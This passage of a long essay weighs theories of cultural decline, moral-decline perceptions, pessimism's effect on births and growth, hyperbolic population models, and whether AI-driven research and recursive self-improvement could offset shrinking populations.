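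Readers on Overcoming Bias also object that "adaptive" does not mean "good". One pointed out that competition between cultures might favour groups that care only about themselves, and somebody who values everyone's welfare equally would want to prevent that. Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. Another reader would rather last for a while with decent values than last longer with bad ones. Hanson's answer shows that survival is necessary for such hopes, but not that a more adaptive culture is a better one. He also overlooks that people can pass on their values to strangers' children.

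Chinese footbinding is an awkward case for Hanson. Families crippled their daughters for nearly a thousand years in villages exposed to famine and war, the conditions he thinks kept culture healthy. Either the custom helped those communities survive, which would mean an adaptive norm can be appalling, or it harmed them and selection under those conditions failed to remove it. Reformers, the sort of activists he distrusts, largely ended it within a couple of generations, without any culture having to die out first. This supports readers who think argument and science can correct bad norms. Hanson could reply that Chinese elites were copying powerful foreigners more than responding to arguments, and he would be partly right.

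A more technical dispute concerns what selection acts on. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose work on cultural evolution Hanson admires, compare falling births to the peacock's tail, which attracts mates at some risk to survival. Long education and a demanding career win admiration, so people copy them even if they end up with fewer children. Hanson agrees that these status markers are dysfunctional, but says they drifted that way because selection didn't stop them. If ideas that reduce births instead spread because they attract more attention, the problem is that selection favours the wrong things, and having more separate cultures would help only if people in some of them admired something else.

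The present and future uniformity of the world's culture is also in doubt. A reader suggested that uniformity peaked with American dominance and that the internet is now splitting people into separate camps. Hanson answered that people in different online camps still live under the same laws, and that the trend towards integration is unmistakable over centuries.

Low fertility is still the only harm for which he has a clear measure. His other suspects include mental illness, drug addiction, tangled laws and excessive spending on medicine and education. When a reader pointed this out on Overcoming Bias, the reply was that drift generally causes many maladaptations, so people should expect more of them. That is a prediction of the theory, not evidence for it. A proper test would choose the norms in advance, measure the harm over time and check whether norms that bind everyone had decayed more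 than habits that individuals can change. The trends on his list also haven't all worsened steadily. American deaths from drug overdoses rose for two decades, then fell by about a quarter in 2024.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the interviewer's follow-up essay for Nothing Human, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts the forecast of collapse. It quotes Boyd, who thinks universities and laboratories have made innovation less dependent on population size, and who would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of 10 billion. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the economic research. Hanson is a bit more optimistic about drift if human-level AI arrives before the decline. On the evidence so far, drift plausibly explains why societies are slow to respond to low birth rates, but as an explanation of anything else it is little more than a suggestion.

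### Does everyone think morals are declining?

Theories of decay appeal to readers partly because many people already feel that others behave worse than they used to. In *The illusion of moral decline*, the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) investigated whether that feeling is reliable. The paper opens with a lament about collapsing morals that sounds modern but was written by the Roman historian Livy more than 2,000 years ago.

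"The Illusion of Moral Decline" draws on 177 survey questions, put to about 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019, on whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said that it had got worse. The proportion who said so was about the same in every decade. Most respondents also said so on 86 per cent of the questions from 59 other countries.

They then asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.91 for the year 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one. Older people reported a larger total decline only because they were looking back over more years, since the decline per year did not depend on age.

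Americans' reports of how people treat one another changed little between 1965 and 2020, though they should have worsened if morals had been falling for seventy years. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 survey questions about current behaviour, such as whether respondents had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. More than 4 million Americans had answered them over that period. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers. Other researchers' laboratory games also show no decline, with cooperation between strangers rising from 1956 to 2017.

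Their explanation combines two known biases. People notice bad news about strangers more than good news, so they think poorly of the present. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so they think better of the past. If this is right, people should perceive less decline among those they know well and in the years before they were born. Both predictions held. Respondents thought that people they knew personally had improved since 2005. In another study, respondents rated people's morality at about 5.1 for 40 years before their own birth, 20 years before it, and the year of their birth, then at 4.96 for the year they turned 20 and 4.27 for 2021. On average, they thought moral decline began around the time they were born.

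There is very strong evidence that people perceive decline, but weaker evidence that none has happened. Many of the old survey questions are vague about what "moral values" means, and the newer studies used only Americans recruited online. Mastroianni and Gilbert also say they have not shown that the two biases cause the illusion.

Their main statistic could also miss a moderate decline. If the share of people who call others helpful had fallen steadily from 55 to 46 per cent over the whole period, the year would still explain less than 0.3 per cent of the variation, because individual answers vary so much. A second analysis also classed nearly all the changes as negligible, but that result depends on how large a change counts as negligible. In one well-known series, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted did fall, from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018.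 Americans may have become less trustworthy, or they may only have come to believe that they have, which would be another case of the illusion.

The study is about everyday kindness and honesty. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out norms whose morality people dispute, such as church attendance, and those are the norms that concern Hanson most. The study also doesn't cover births or deadlocked legislatures. It does remove one common argument for decay, because if people perceive decline in every decade, whether or not it is happening, their perception is very poor evidence that it is happening now.

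### Collapses that did not come

The western Roman Empire lasted about five hundred years after Livy complained of moral decline. In the 1930s the statistician Enid Charles calculated that if fertility kept falling, the population of England and Wales could shrink to a small fraction of its size within a century. It is now more than 60 million, about 50 percent larger than it was then. Famines did not occur on the scale Ehrlich predicted. Given this record, it is sensible to distrust anyone who gives a date for collapse.

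The failure of past warnings doesn't show that the next one is false. If a civilisation had a 0.3 per cent chance of collapsing in any given year, it would last about three centuries on average. It would still have about a 74 per cent chance of surviving a particular century, and everyone who had predicted its fall during those years would look foolish. A century of false alarms is therefore likely even if the danger is serious. People can also look back on failed predictions about their own civilisation only if it has survived, so the record they see is bound to look reassuring.

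Many civilisations have fallen, but a reader of Overcoming Bias explains that claims of decay don't help predict which ones will, because someone always makes them, during long periods of stability as well as before collapses. Hanson and Douthat are also hard to prove wrong, because both describe a slow process and neither names a year.

Some predictions of collapse have come true. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to break it up, so he was wrong about the cause and seven years early. Emmanuel Todd, a French historian and demographer, predicted the Soviet Union's fall in 1976 with better evidence. He noticed that infant mortality was rising, which is very unusual for an industrial country in peacetime, and that the authorities had stopped publishing the figures.

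## Whether pessimism lowers births and growth

A society's pessimism about itself may help cause its decline, whereas Todd and Amalrik could not bring down the Soviet Union by predicting its fall. People who expect decline might have fewer children or block more building. Both camps make this argument. The Washington Examiner's *Civilizational sadness* blames a sad and fearful culture for falling marriage and birth rates, and adds that having fewer babies makes the culture sadder. On the hopeful side, an essay in Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history and philosophy of progress, claims that progress requires people to believe in it.

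### Dutch adults and their first child

The best evidence on births comes from LISS, a panel of Dutch households recruited at random from a national address list. In *Societal Pessimism and the Transition to Parenthood*, Ivanova and Balbo (2024) used 18 questions that new members have answered since 2010. These ask whether life for the coming generation will be better or worse than today in areas such as money, work, relationships and the environment. Ivanova and Balbo averaged 15 of the answers into a score from 1 ("much better than today") through 4 (no change) to 7 ("much worse"). They left out the three questions on the environment because people gave very similar answers about their own future surroundings and the next generation's.

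They then followed 1,807 childless people, women who had joined before the age of 40 and men who had joined before 45. Each reported about six times on average, and 262 of them became parents by 2022. The statistical model treats every year as a new chance to have a first child. If *p* is the probability of doing so in a given year, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −0.18 × pessimism + other terms.

The other terms adjust for age, sex, education, year of joining and whether the person had a partner the year before. Each extra point of pessimism multiplies the odds of becoming a parent by e^(−0.18), or about 0.84, a reduction of roughly a sixth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that reduction is 5 to 27 per cent, so the true effect could be very small or fairly large.

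For a woman of average age with a partner, the predicted chance of having a first child in a given year is 15 per cent if she thinks everything will be much better, 9 per cent if she expects no change and 6 per cent if she thinks everything will be much worse. Hardly anyone held such extreme views, as the average score was 3.97, almost "the same as today", with a standard deviation of 0.91. Being one standard deviation more pessimistic lowers the predicted chance from 9 per cent to about 7.7 per cent. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, 61 per cent of the neutral women and 55 per cent of the more pessimistic women would have had a child. Having a partner mattered far more, multiplying the odds by about seven.

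The link between pessimism and births was statistically significant for women (−0.22) but not for men (−0.14). The two estimates were close and had wide margins of error, so this is weak evidence of a real difference, and Ivanova and Balbo warn against reading much into it. When they tested each area of life separately, pessimism about relationships, money and work was significantly linked to births, while pessimism about social mobility and well-being was not, though these estimates were also close together.

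### Cause or excuse

Depressed or poor people might be more pessimistic and also have fewer children. Ivanova and Balbo (2024) checked for this in *Future fears*. Pessimism correlated only weakly with depressive feelings and with dissatisfaction about money (0.11 in both cases), and adjusting for both did not change the result. They also found that people were more hopeful about their own future than about the next generation's, so people evidently distinguish between the two.

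Two gaps in the model seem more serious. It omits religion, although religious people tend to have more children and may well be more optimistic about the future, and it omits how much people wanted a child when they joined the study. The economist David Friedman calls pessimism "a cause of, or excuse for" not having children, and the Dutch data can't easily separate the two. People who have never wanted children may see the state of the world as a respectable reason not to have them, and couples planning a family have a motive to be optimistic. Asking people about the future before they have children doesn't solve this, because many know years in advance whether they want them.

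The model could also understate the effect of pessimism. If pessimists are less inclined to look for a partner, adjusting for partnership removes part of that effect. Nobody yet knows whether the pessimists will end up with fewer children or only have them later, since most were still young enough to become parents when the data ended.

Even if the whole link is causal, pessimism explains little of the recent fall in Dutch births. The total fertility rate in the Netherlands dropped from about 1.8 in 2010 to 1.5 in 2022, but Ivanova and Balbo found no year in which new members were especially gloomy. Among equally pessimistic people, joining two years later was associated with about the same drop in the odds of becoming a parent as one extra point of pessimism. So pessimism may help explain why some Dutch women have children and others don't, but the decline over time must have come mostly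 from something else.

### Climate worry

Putting the environmental questions back into the Dutch measure gave similar results, but those questions are more about things like clean air and water than climate. Most research on climate worry has asked people about their intentions, and many of those asked were students, who have plenty of time to change their minds. In *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (2022), Ben Lockwood, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald looked at actual births among several thousand British adults who were childless at the start. After adjusting for age, education, marital status, mental health and other factors, they calculated that a person with no interest in living an environmentally friendly life was about 60 per cent more likely to have a child than a deeply committed environmentalist.

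Like the 15 and 6 per cent in the Dutch study, this figure compares opposite ends of a scale. It is also based on how people live, which is an imperfect guide to how worried they are. A committed environmentalist might avoid having children because she fears for them, or because another person would add to emissions. Only the first motive is pessimism about the child's future, and a more hopeful forecast might not change the second. She may also differ from her neighbours in religion or politics.

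Neither study says much about the world as a whole, since green lifestyles can hardly explain a fall in births as steep as Guatemala's.

### Progress in old English books

The argument that pessimism about growth is self-fulfilling usually starts with the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton spread the belief that understanding nature could improve human life, and that Britain industrialised first partly because it had skilled craftsmen who could act on that belief. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) looked for this belief in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

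In a January 2024 draft, Almelhem and colleagues analysed 173,031 scanned works from a digital library, ignoring the order of the words. An algorithm found 60 topics, or groups of words that tend to occur in the same book. They used these topics to score every book as a mixture of science, religion and political economy. For example, an 1831 report by the engineer George Stephenson on a proposed Irish railway scored 13 per cent science, 76 per cent political economy and 11 per cent religion.

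They then counted seven words in each book ("progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration" and "betterment") and divided the total by the book's length. They excluded words, such as "development", that were not yet in use in 1643, the year Newton was born. They also measured how industrial each book was by counting words from the indexes of a Victorian handbook of machinery, in which the most common entry was "crane".

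During the eighteenth century, words about progress became more common in books that combined the language of science with that of political economy, but not in books of pure science. Among the books that combined the two, the industrial ones showed the increase earliest. This pattern fits Mokyr's theory quite well, because he thinks the important change was in attitudes to useful knowledge.

The revised dating gives less support to the self-fulfilling argument. In the January 2024 draft, industrial works became more progress-oriented from the seventeenth century, but the published version moves the start to the eighteenth. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, so belief in progress preceded it by much less than the draft suggested. If belief in progress and industry grew at nearly the same time, either could have encouraged the other.

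Another difficulty is that, until about 1800, English printers used a long *s* that scanning software often reads as an *f*. Almelhem and colleagues corrected obvious cases such as "juftice" by hand, but one of the 60 topics in the draft still consists of "fame", "fee", "fever", "cafe", "fet", "ufe" and "feem", which are mostly misread words. "Rise" easily becomes "rife", a real word that a careful corrector might leave alone. A count of progress words could therefore go up around 1800 because printers changed their type. This makes the overall trend less reliable. It can't easily explain the main result, though, since the misreadings should affect sermons and engineering books of the same year about equally.

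The mix of surviving books also changed. In a later draft, Almelhem and colleagues acknowledge that authors moved from Latin to English and that different kinds of people may have started writing books. If scholars who would once have described a pump in Latin began doing so in English, English books would contain more language about improvement even if nobody had changed their mind. In addition, only books that libraries kept could be scanned. Almelhem and colleagues argue that this biases the results against their finding, but they are assuming, plausibly it seems, that early books about progress were more likely to survive than other early books.

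The researchers say that their regressions do not show cause and effect. Their study is good evidence that writers on practical science talked more about improvement as Britain industrialised, but only weak evidence that this talk helped bring about industrialisation.

### Less progress, more worry

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, applied the argument to the present in a January 2024 column, which Today in the Markets reposted. He writes that terms for progress, improvement and the future have become about 25 per cent less frequent in Western books since the 1960s, while terms for threats, risks and worries have become several times more common. He thinks this shift helps to explain slower growth. In the accompanying thread, *Western society is shifting away from a culture of progress*, he writes that a society preoccupied with downsides blocks things that a society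 that believes in progress would build.

Burn-Murdoch draws his historical evidence from Britain and Spain. He says the two countries were about equally rich before the Industrial Revolution, but Spain took up the language of progress some 200 years later than Britain and also industrialised some 200 years later. In both countries the language changed before growth sped up. This is suggestive, but the two countries also differed in their coal, wages, politics and religion. Burn-Murdoch himself mentions the economic historian Robert Allen, who thinks high wages and cheap energy gave British firms a reason to mechanise.

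The mix of books in the collection strongly affects word counts for recent decades. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds showed in 2015 that the share of scientific and academic writing in Google Books, the largest collection of digitised books, grew over the twentieth century. Medical textbooks often use "risk" without expressing pessimism, so an increase in the word may reflect more textbooks or better statistics, as well as more worry.

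Words also go in and out of fashion. "Innovation" has become much more common since the 1960s, and counting it as a progress word would make the trend look more optimistic. Their meanings change too. Almelhem and colleagues cite the historian Paul Slack, who found that "improvement" referred mainly to farming until the late seventeenth century. A simple count also can't distinguish a book that celebrates progress from one that calls it a myth.

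Even if Western writers have become more worried, slow growth could be the reason. Burn-Murdoch had earlier discussed a study suggesting that people who grew up with low growth are more likely to think that one person's gain is another's loss. If that is right, stagnation causes at least some of the pessimism that he blames for it. Pessimism and slow growth could each contribute to the other, but word counts cannot show how large either effect is.

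The timing does not settle the question either. A reader of Roots of Progress objected that belief in progress fell sharply after the First World War, yet growth was strong in the 1920s and again from 1947 to 1973. Those who think pessimism slows growth can reply that the effect is delayed, but they need to say how long the delay is, as with claims about slow-acting technologies. Pessimism also does not reliably follow bad times. According to New Left Review, talk of decadence increased with earlier downturns, but editorials and letters in The Times showed no such increase in 2008.

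The Washington Examiner applies Burn-Murdoch's chart to births and notes that the mood darkened around the time Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. But American fertility peaked in 1957 and had already fallen by about a third when the book came out in 1968.

### Would more hopeful stories help?

In a summary for the Population Council, Ivanova and Balbo warn that efforts to raise birth rates may fall short if they don't address societal pessimism. Their study can't show this, because it didn't test any attempt to change people's outlook, but it allows a rough upper estimate. If the whole Dutch link between pessimism and first births were causal, and a campaign made everyone half a point more hopeful (more than half a standard deviation), the odds of a first birth would rise by about 9 per cent. If later births rose in proportion, a fertility rate of 1.5 would become about 1.6. That increase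 would compare well with the effect of most baby bonuses, but the new rate would still be far below replacement, and no one has shown that a campaign could shift opinion that much.

People may also have good reasons to be pessimistic. If a young couple expects the next generation to struggle for work and money, a better job market would probably help them more than a hopeful account of the future. Ivanova and Balbo themselves put improving young adults' living conditions first.

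Worrying about a danger can also lead people to prevent it. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them, and the layer is now recovering. In a word count, all of this would register as talk of threats. Burn-Murdoch allows for such cases when he distinguishes treating problems as challenges from fretting over them, but his chart doesn't separate the two.

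The English books give a further reason to doubt that cheerfulness is what matters. As a check, Almelhem and colleagues counted optimistic words such as "hopeful", "cheerful" and "rosy". The books that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented but not more optimistic, and they were among the least optimistic. Martin Clare's *The Motion of Fluids* (1735), which scored high for both industry and progress, covers siphons, pumps and engines and promises to be clear enough for "the Unlearned". Stephenson's railway report is largely about costs and revenues. If books like these helped Britain industrialise, they probably did so by teaching readers how things worked and what they would cost.

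## Accelerating growth and whether AI can replace missing people

The world's population was growing faster and faster long before England industrialized. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains this with a feedback loop that combines Malthus's argument with Simon's. People invent better ways to farm, better farming feeds more people, and the extra people invent more.

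### Why the loop speeds up

Suppose *N* people farm a fixed amount of land using a stock of ideas *A*. Output is A N^(1−m), where *m* is the share of output that goes to landowners, so average income is A/N^m. Whenever income rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back. In the long run, N^m rises in proportion to A, so the population grows 1/*m* times as fast as the stock of ideas. Kremer thinks a third is a generous estimate of *m*. If *m* is a third, doubling the stock of ideas would let the land support eight times as many people.

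Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Ideas then grow at the rate *g*N, where *g* is one person's contribution, and

growth rate of population = (g/m) × N.

An exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double, but in Kremer's loop a population twice as large doubles in half the time. If 100 million people need 1,000 years to double, the next doubling takes 500 years, the one after that 250, and so on. However many doublings there are, they take less than 2,000 years in total, so the formula gives an infinite population at 2,000 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

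Kremer compared the prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. A selection shows the pattern.

| Date | Population | Growth per year from then to the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
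| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Over the whole series, each extra billion people goes with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and population alone accounts for roughly nine tenths of the variation. The middle of the series fits much less well. From 4000 to 1000 BC, when there were between 7 and 50 million people, the population grew by about 0.07 per cent a year. In the first thousand years AD, with about 200 million people, it grew by about 0.04 per cent a year, although the loop should have made it grow several times as fast as before. Plagues and wars may explain some of the shortfall, and the oldest figures are partly guesswork. But the numbers would also fit a history with a few large bursts of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and no steady acceleration in between.

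### Friday, 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had found the same pattern in 1960. Animals compete for food as their numbers rise, they reasoned, but people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger human population might protect itself better and grow faster. In the journal *Science*, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

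N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where *t* is the date in years. Since 0.99 is almost 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left halves. When no time is left, the population is infinite. They named the day as Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday, although their own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

TIME introduced von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race". Kremer assumes that the date was a joke. For decades, though, the real population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. The formula gives about 4.7 billion for 1987, when roughly 5 billion people were alive. That year the management professor Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The formula's figure passed the real population in the 1990s. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people,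 but the real number was a little over 8 billion.

A fuller version of Kremer's model explains why population growth slowed. While ideas came slowly, births kept pace with them and nobody got much richer. Once there were enough people for ideas to grow faster than the population could, income per person began to rise. Parents have fewer children at higher incomes, so better technology stopped producing more people. World population growth is now below 1 per cent a year.

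Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted governments to bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. The world has reached roughly that number, mostly without compulsion. Kremer noted in 1993 that if rich populations went on to shrink, the total population would tend towards zero. Jones later worked out this case in detail.

### Machines in the idea equation

AI could restore the loop because research doesn't have to come from people. Take Jones's equation for the growth of ideas and replace the number of people with research effort *S*, human or machine:

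Ȧ/A = α S^λ A^(−β).

If *S* rises by 10 per cent a year, ideas grow in the long run at λ/β times that rate, as they do with a growing population in Jones's model. With λ = 1 and β = 3, they grow by about 3.3 per cent a year. Population size no longer appears in the equation, so the population could shrink every year while those alive grew steadily richer. If productivity growth started at 1 per cent, it would pass 2 per cent after about 12 years and 3 per cent after about 30.

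Growth of ten per cent a year would be hard to sustain indefinitely, because research effort would reach about 14,000 times today's level after a century. Still, *S* would fall in an economy that had to rely on people alone.

So far, *S* has grown for reasons outside the equation. Now suppose that better ideas also increase research effort, because they lead to better software, cheaper chips and more money to spend on both. If *S* rises in proportion to A^θ, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(λθ−β). When λθ is less than β, growth slows because each advance helps the next too little to offset the rising difficulty. When the two are equal, growth is steady. When λθ is greater than β, each advance speeds up the next, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date, as von Foerster's did. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a 1 per cent improvement in ideas would have to produce more than 3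 per cent more research effort for growth to accelerate.

Kremer's loop is a special case of this. In his model *S* was the number of people, and θ was 1/*m*, or 3 if landowners got a third of output. With Jones's values for λ and β, a θ of 3 is exactly the borderline, so the loop would have produced steady rather than accelerating growth. Kremer gets acceleration because the difficulty of finding ideas rises much more slowly in his model. A version with machines and buildings, in which land's share is only a tenth, would accelerate even with Jones's values. It is therefore hard to infer from history how strong an AI loop has to be, because the answer depends on how hard ideas were to find as far back as the Bronze Age.

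Even mathematically explosive growth can look unimpressive for a long time. Productivity would reach infinity in 1/((λθ − β) × today's growth rate) years, which is a century if θ is 4 and productivity is growing by 1 per cent a year.

### The case for an explosion

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether the world economy could grow about ten times as fast as it does now if AI could do nearly all the work people do, in factories and offices as well as laboratories.

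Economists usually assume that twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much. If ideas also improve, output more than doubles. This doesn't cause explosive growth in today's economy, because firms can use extra output to buy more machines but not to make more workers. If AI can do the work, firms can use extra output to add workers too. Suppose that a system costing $50,000 does a job that pays $50,000 a year, and that running it costs little. Its owner could buy a second one after a year and four more within the next two, while a child born at the same time would still be many years from working. Pay for such work would fall as the systems multiplied, so the doubling would slow, but the number of systems could grow a great deal first.

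Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the main objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. They find most of them unlikely to be decisive, and conclude that explosive growth is plausible but that nobody should be highly confident of it. That conclusion seems fair, since the argument depends on what AI will be able to do. If AI could replace people at almost everything, one would need a strong reason to expect growth to stay at 3 per cent. Much of the dispute is about which tasks would still need people, and how much they would limit growth.

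### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. Free bricks don't produce a house if there is nobody to wire it. If AI performed a set of tasks without limit, and those tasks now make up a share *s* of the economy, output would be

(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1−e))

times today's level. The number *e* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks must come in fixed proportions, and at 1 the formula gives infinite output.

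Jones and Tonetti set *e* at 0.3 and suppose that AI takes over half of paid work, or about a third of the economy, and does it infinitely well. Output then rises by only 19 per cent (they print 18). With *e* at 0.5 it rises by half, and with *e* at 0.75 it more than triples. The result therefore depends heavily on *e*, which economists have estimated from decades in which machines took over tasks gradually.

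They then simulate future growth under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines got better at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. The second scenario is more a stress test than a forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

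The underlying measurements are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, their lower estimate of the gap between machines and people in American business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Both simulations also assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year. In the business-as-usual version, long-run growth is 19 times the rate of population growth, so it would be zero with a constant population. With a shrinking population, income would eventually level off, as it does in Jones's earlier model, though perhaps at a very high level. In the computer version, growth explodes even if the population is constant. AI that improves only as fast as past machines would therefore delay the problem of missing people but not solve it.

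Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that almost all the weak links have to go before growth takes off. Deciding which matrix is worth inverting, for example, still takes a person, even though a computer can do the inversion instantly.

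That example may soon be out of date. The weak-links argument is persuasive for the next ten years, because buildings, drug trials and permits all take time. Extending it to fifty years requires identifying tasks that will still need a person. Jones and Tonetti suggest, as examples, calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. If such work made up 5 per cent of tasks and machines did everything else without limit, their formula gives about 3.6 times today's output. Further growth would then depend on how fast people got better at the remaining tasks.

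### AI research on AI

In 2026, the best place to look for a loop is inside the AI companies, which use their own models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before early 2025. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's use of coding agents there cost almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August.

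These figures show that researchers use AI a great deal, but the length of a program doesn't indicate whether it contains a discovery. Deciding what to try next is more central to research. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on such decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, against 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, though they still fail at most complex debugging. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI.

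Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop can keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, meaning developers get 15 per cent more out of the same computing power. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so 15 per cent more efficiency takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

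They roughly estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was close to zero. Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than tenfold.

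Several adjustments could move that estimate a long way, in both directions.

- Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also applies to people's work, and salaries are only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing power stayed the same, a fourfold gain in labour might raise total research effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.
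- The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit seems to be growing. If half the gain, from twofold to fourfold, came with the last four points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold.
- Estimates of how fast algorithms improve run from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, with research effort still tripling, the threshold itself drops to about 7 per cent.

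Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculations support that caution, since they provide only weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself in September 2026 and hardly any evidence that it won't do so later.

Watching the pace of progress won't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI can advance quickly without self-amplifying feedback, that such feedback can begin before anyone notices a speed-up, and that it can end as research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple reason to expect temporary speed-ups. If a training run has two equally costly parts and AI makes one of them free, the cost halves once, and further progress depends on the part AI can't improve. Local opposition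 could also slow AI development. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Faster progress inside AI companies also might not spread to other fields. Models could keep improving at the tasks that help to train models, which computers can check quickly, while medical researchers still have to wait for patients to finish a trial.

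### How much help would be enough?

Replacing missing researchers requires much less from AI than a growth explosion would. Suppose the population falls by 1 per cent a year and people want income to keep growing by 1 per cent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort has to rise by 3 per cent a year. Since the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, each one has to get about 4 per cent more done every year. If AI made all researchers four times as productive and then never improved again, that one gain would be enough to meet this requirement for about 35 years.

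This is the most hopeful calculation in the debate about population and ideas, and it requires only useful tools that keep improving. But it assumes that the gain reaches all research. A fourfold gain for programmers would help far less if people who run clinical trials gained nothing. And if some part of research always needs people, a population that shrinks for ever must eventually have too few of them to do it, though perhaps only after several centuries.

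### Too few workers

Ageing countries will run short of workers long before they run short of inventors. AI lets employers who can't find staff automate office work that older machines couldn't do. Output need not fall when a large generation retires if machines take over enough of its jobs.

Pensions are harder, because they depend on how a country divides its output. If three workers support each pensioner and a pension is half the average wage, workers pay a sixth of their wages in contributions. If the ratio falls to one and a half workers for each pensioner, they pay a third. Doubling everyone's productivity lowers that share only if pensions rise more slowly than wages. If pensions only kept their purchasing power while wages doubled, contributions would go back to a sixth.

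AI could also reduce the wages on which payroll contributions are levied. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can eventually do every task, all national income ends up going to the owners of capital. A government that relied on payroll contributions would then have nothing to collect, even though the country would be richer than any in history. It could tax profits or own shares in companies instead, but it would need to arrange this while voters still had the power to insist on it.

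### What machines would not replace

A smaller population also means fewer customers. AI could make up for this in money terms, since a market shrinks only if total income does. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year and income per person rises by 3 per cent, total spending still grows by about 2 per cent. The loss remains where the number of people matters more than their wealth. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 80,000 patients in a world of 8 billion and 10,000 in a world of 1 billion, and AI would not add to that number. AI might still make a drug for the disease cheap enough to develop, but it would be less help to a novelist writing in a language with a few thousand readers left.

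Carers are harder to replace. Machines can lift a patient or watch for falls, and they may soon do much more. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots tended to employ more carers than similar homes without them, so the robots seem to have helped staff more than they replaced them. AI could also ease the shortage indirectly if people who lose office jobs move into care. But many old people would rather have a visit from a daughter than from even an excellent machine, and in a country of one-child families they may not have a daughter.

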